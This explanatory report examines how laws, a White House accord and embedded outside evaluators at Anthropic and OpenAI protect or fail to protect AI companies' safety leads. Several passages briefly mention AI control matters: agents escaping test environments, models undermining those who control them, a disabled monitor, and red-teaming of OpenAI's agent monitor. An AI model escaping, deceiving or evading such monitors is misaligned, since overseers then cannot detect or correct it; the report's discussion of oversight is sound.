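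The GDPR does not specify who chooses the data protection officer. Management can appoint someone agreeable, and the law sets no minimum term and requires no board vote. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, reported on a survey with more than 17,000 replies. The results were fairly encouraging, but some officers lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management, even though the GDPR's rules are binding and carry large fines.

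### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning serious, large-scale harms such as a major cyberattack. It does not require them to have a safety lead. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives more detail on who should do the work. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

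In that chapter, signatories commit to defining "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the company. One arrangement is presumed sufficient under the code, and it closely resembles the three lines model. The heads of research and product own the risks their work creates. Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those risks are handled, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A board committee oversees them, and an internal or external auditor checks the whole process.

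Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could not fill that last role. OpenAI could give the role to somebody else or, because the code does not require this structure, argue that a different one works equally well. It is unclear which OpenAI has done.

The code also requires signatories to give those responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, with management overseeing the allocation. Like Meta's promise to its director, this requirement doesn't specify an amount. On ratings, the code calls for incentives and enough independence to let staff assess risks without bias. It also forbids retaliation, including "negative evaluations", against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. A safety lead could therefore challenge a bad rating that followed a report to the European Commission, but would have a weaker case if the rating followed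 an argument with the head of research about a launch date.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not seem to have fined any developer so far over its treatment of safety staff.

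### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. The law does not prescribe specific practices, so each developer can decide how much power to give a safety lead.

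The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks could still be useful. If a developer's framework said that only the board may dismiss the safety lead, and the chief executive did so without the board, California's attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee in 2025.

SB 53 gives safety staff stronger protection when they warn of danger. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes a safety lead almost exactly. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Their employer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger"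 from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

The first of those grounds fills a gap in the companies' own reporting channels, which mostly cover breaches of policy. A safety lead may believe that a lawful, properly approved release could help someone spread a dangerous virus. The lead can say so in a memo to the chief executive and invoke SB 53 if dismissed. The lead must show that the memo contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the lead anyway.

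Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, though they need not share a report with an officer it accuses.

However, SB 53's list of people to whom staff may report does not include evaluators at outside nonprofits such as METR. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might be protected for serious warnings they gave their superiors, but probably not for anything they told METR. A lawsuit also comes after the lead has lost the job, and perhaps long after the company has released the model.

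New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles California's SB 53, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the final version appears to replace this with California's general wording on governance. The act has no whistleblower section, so a safety lead in New York would rely on the state's general law against retaliation.

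Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) singles out Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws for requiring safety audits. An auditor could discover that a developer had given its safety team too little computing power, but requiring audits does not by itself protect employees who help the auditor find such problems. Crowell & Moring also reports that California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

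| Rule | Appointment | Rating and pay | Resources | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for data protection officers | Company must appoint a qualified person | No penalty for doing the job | Company must provide what the job needs | Not for doing the job |
| EU code of practice | Company must assign responsibilities | No bad evaluation for reporting to authorities | Staff, money, information and computing power | Not for reporting to authorities |
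| California's SB 53 | No rule | No retaliation for protected warnings | No rule | Not for protected warnings |
| New York's RAISE Act | No rule in the final version, it seems | No rule of its own | No rule | No rule of its own |

None of the AI rules requires a developer to ask its board before it appoints or dismisses a safety lead.

### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not sign.

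The accord has four layers. Suppose a developer wants to prevent an AI agent from breaking out of its test environment. The first layer is the controls, such as software that watches the agent and raises an alarm. The second is an internal team that checks that the alarm works and that someone repairs any fault. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that separately assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone below it and makes sure the company fixes what they found.

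The second layer, an internal team, is the closest to a safety lead's work. Business Standard reports that companies are to "empower" this team. But neither that account nor those of Mascellino and Crowell & Moring mention any rule on who appoints, rates, funds or may dismiss the team. The three accounts describe the outside auditor and the board committee as independent, but not the internal team. A developer could apparently comply even if the team answers to the head of research, whose controls it has to check.

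The committee might correct some of this if it hears from the internal team in person, because the safety lead would then have a route to the directors that several developers have never publicly offered. The lead would gain little if the chief executive presented the team's findings instead. xAI would probably have to change the most to meet the accord, since it has published no board-level safeguard.

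The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The accord does not provide for a government auditor or a common method of testing. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

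### METR inside Anthropic

Developers have used outside testers for years, on looser terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and free computing power but did not formally commit to future access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

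The third layer of the accord calls for more regular evaluation by outsiders. Anthropic had already promised this on 12 September, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the secret material and publish their conclusions.

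Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, and that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

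Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far but cannot reveal what was redacted. These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker rights than METR. It is developing three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

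Critics doubt that evaluators chosen by a developer can be independent of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It can also afford to turn down work from a developer. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In May it publicly contradicted Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which stated that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion.

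The objection is stronger against the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic is funding that work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Nothing suggests that Accenture's payment depends on what it finds, but a consultant that hopes to keep a billion-dollar partnership has reason to avoid offending its partner. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a common fund or from governments.

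### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and used the same phrase, "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

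Each of the four has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

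| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | About as much as Anthropic's risk assessors, with a few exceptions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests and records |
| Length | No end date known | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can publish | Their conclusions, with narrow redactions they can dispute | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | A report on released models only, after OpenAI redacts non-public information |

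Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor during a training run. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can reasonably want protection against mistaken gossip, but the rule also lets it decide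 whether the public learns what its staff know when Apollo has no independent evidence.

Critics mostly accuse OpenAI of delivering less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, NPR reported. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers dismissed in October, called Altman's earlier phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors may investigate and has given each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

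Thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but notes that none of the four will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. This is probably the most important omission for a safety lead. An assessor who compared the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with what OpenAI then did could tell the public whether anyone had overruled the company's safety staff.

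OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, wrote that the assessors would have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". The company has some reason to start small, since it has never had four outside groups working with access to its secrets. But the limits are harder to accept because Altman had promised more two months earlier.

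### Do outside assessors replace a safety lead?

Embedded assessors have an advantage over employees because the developer does not rate them and cannot stop their careers. Transluce also has a written right to take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. No published rule gives Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, a comparable right. If her teams found a serious weakness and her superiors were unwilling to act on it, the committee might hear about it from an assessor on a six-week pilot before it heard from her.

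Assessors cannot hold back a release, and they are seldom present when decisions are made. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began with two days at OpenAI and grew to six, according to Mother Jones. The three investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. A safety lead works at the company all year and can ask for changes while a model is still in training.

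Assessors also depend on what insiders tell them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers worked from drafts and other material Anthropic shared, and had to assume that it was answering many of their questions in good faith. At OpenAI, Korbak was METR's technical contact and argued for more access on its behalf. An evaluator whose contact is afraid to do that will see less and may never learn what is missing.

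A hypothetical example illustrates how much employees' fear of speaking up could matter. Suppose assessors have a 30% chance of finding a hidden problem by themselves, and one employee knows about it. If there is a 50% chance that the employee tells them, their overall chance of learning about the problem is 65%. If fear reduces the employee's chance of telling them to 10%, the overall chance falls to 37%, even though the assessors' access and skill are the same.

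A safety lead whose job is secure can reduce that fear by telling staff that they may speak to the assessors and by defending them if a manager objects. The lead can also get the company to fix the problems that assessors find. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Someone inside OpenAI then had to get engineers to fix them while other teams wanted the same engineers for a launch.

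Outside assessors can also help the safety lead. A head of research can dismiss a lead's worry as excessive caution more easily than a published METR report that supports it. But a lead who disagrees with the assessors may be worse off, because management can choose the milder opinion. Managers could also cite the assessors as a reason to give the internal team less money, although the accord asks for both.

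Assessors who want to return have a reason to be cautious in their criticism. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI will be deciding on Transluce's future access at about the time it reads the first report. A safety lead whose superior decides on their next post faces a stronger version of this pressure. Transluce has promised to publish every refusal, which should make the pressure harder for OpenAI to exploit. The longer assessment is also meant to cover how test results inform decisions to release models, which would give outsiders their first look at what happens to the findings of Jain's teams after she passes them on.
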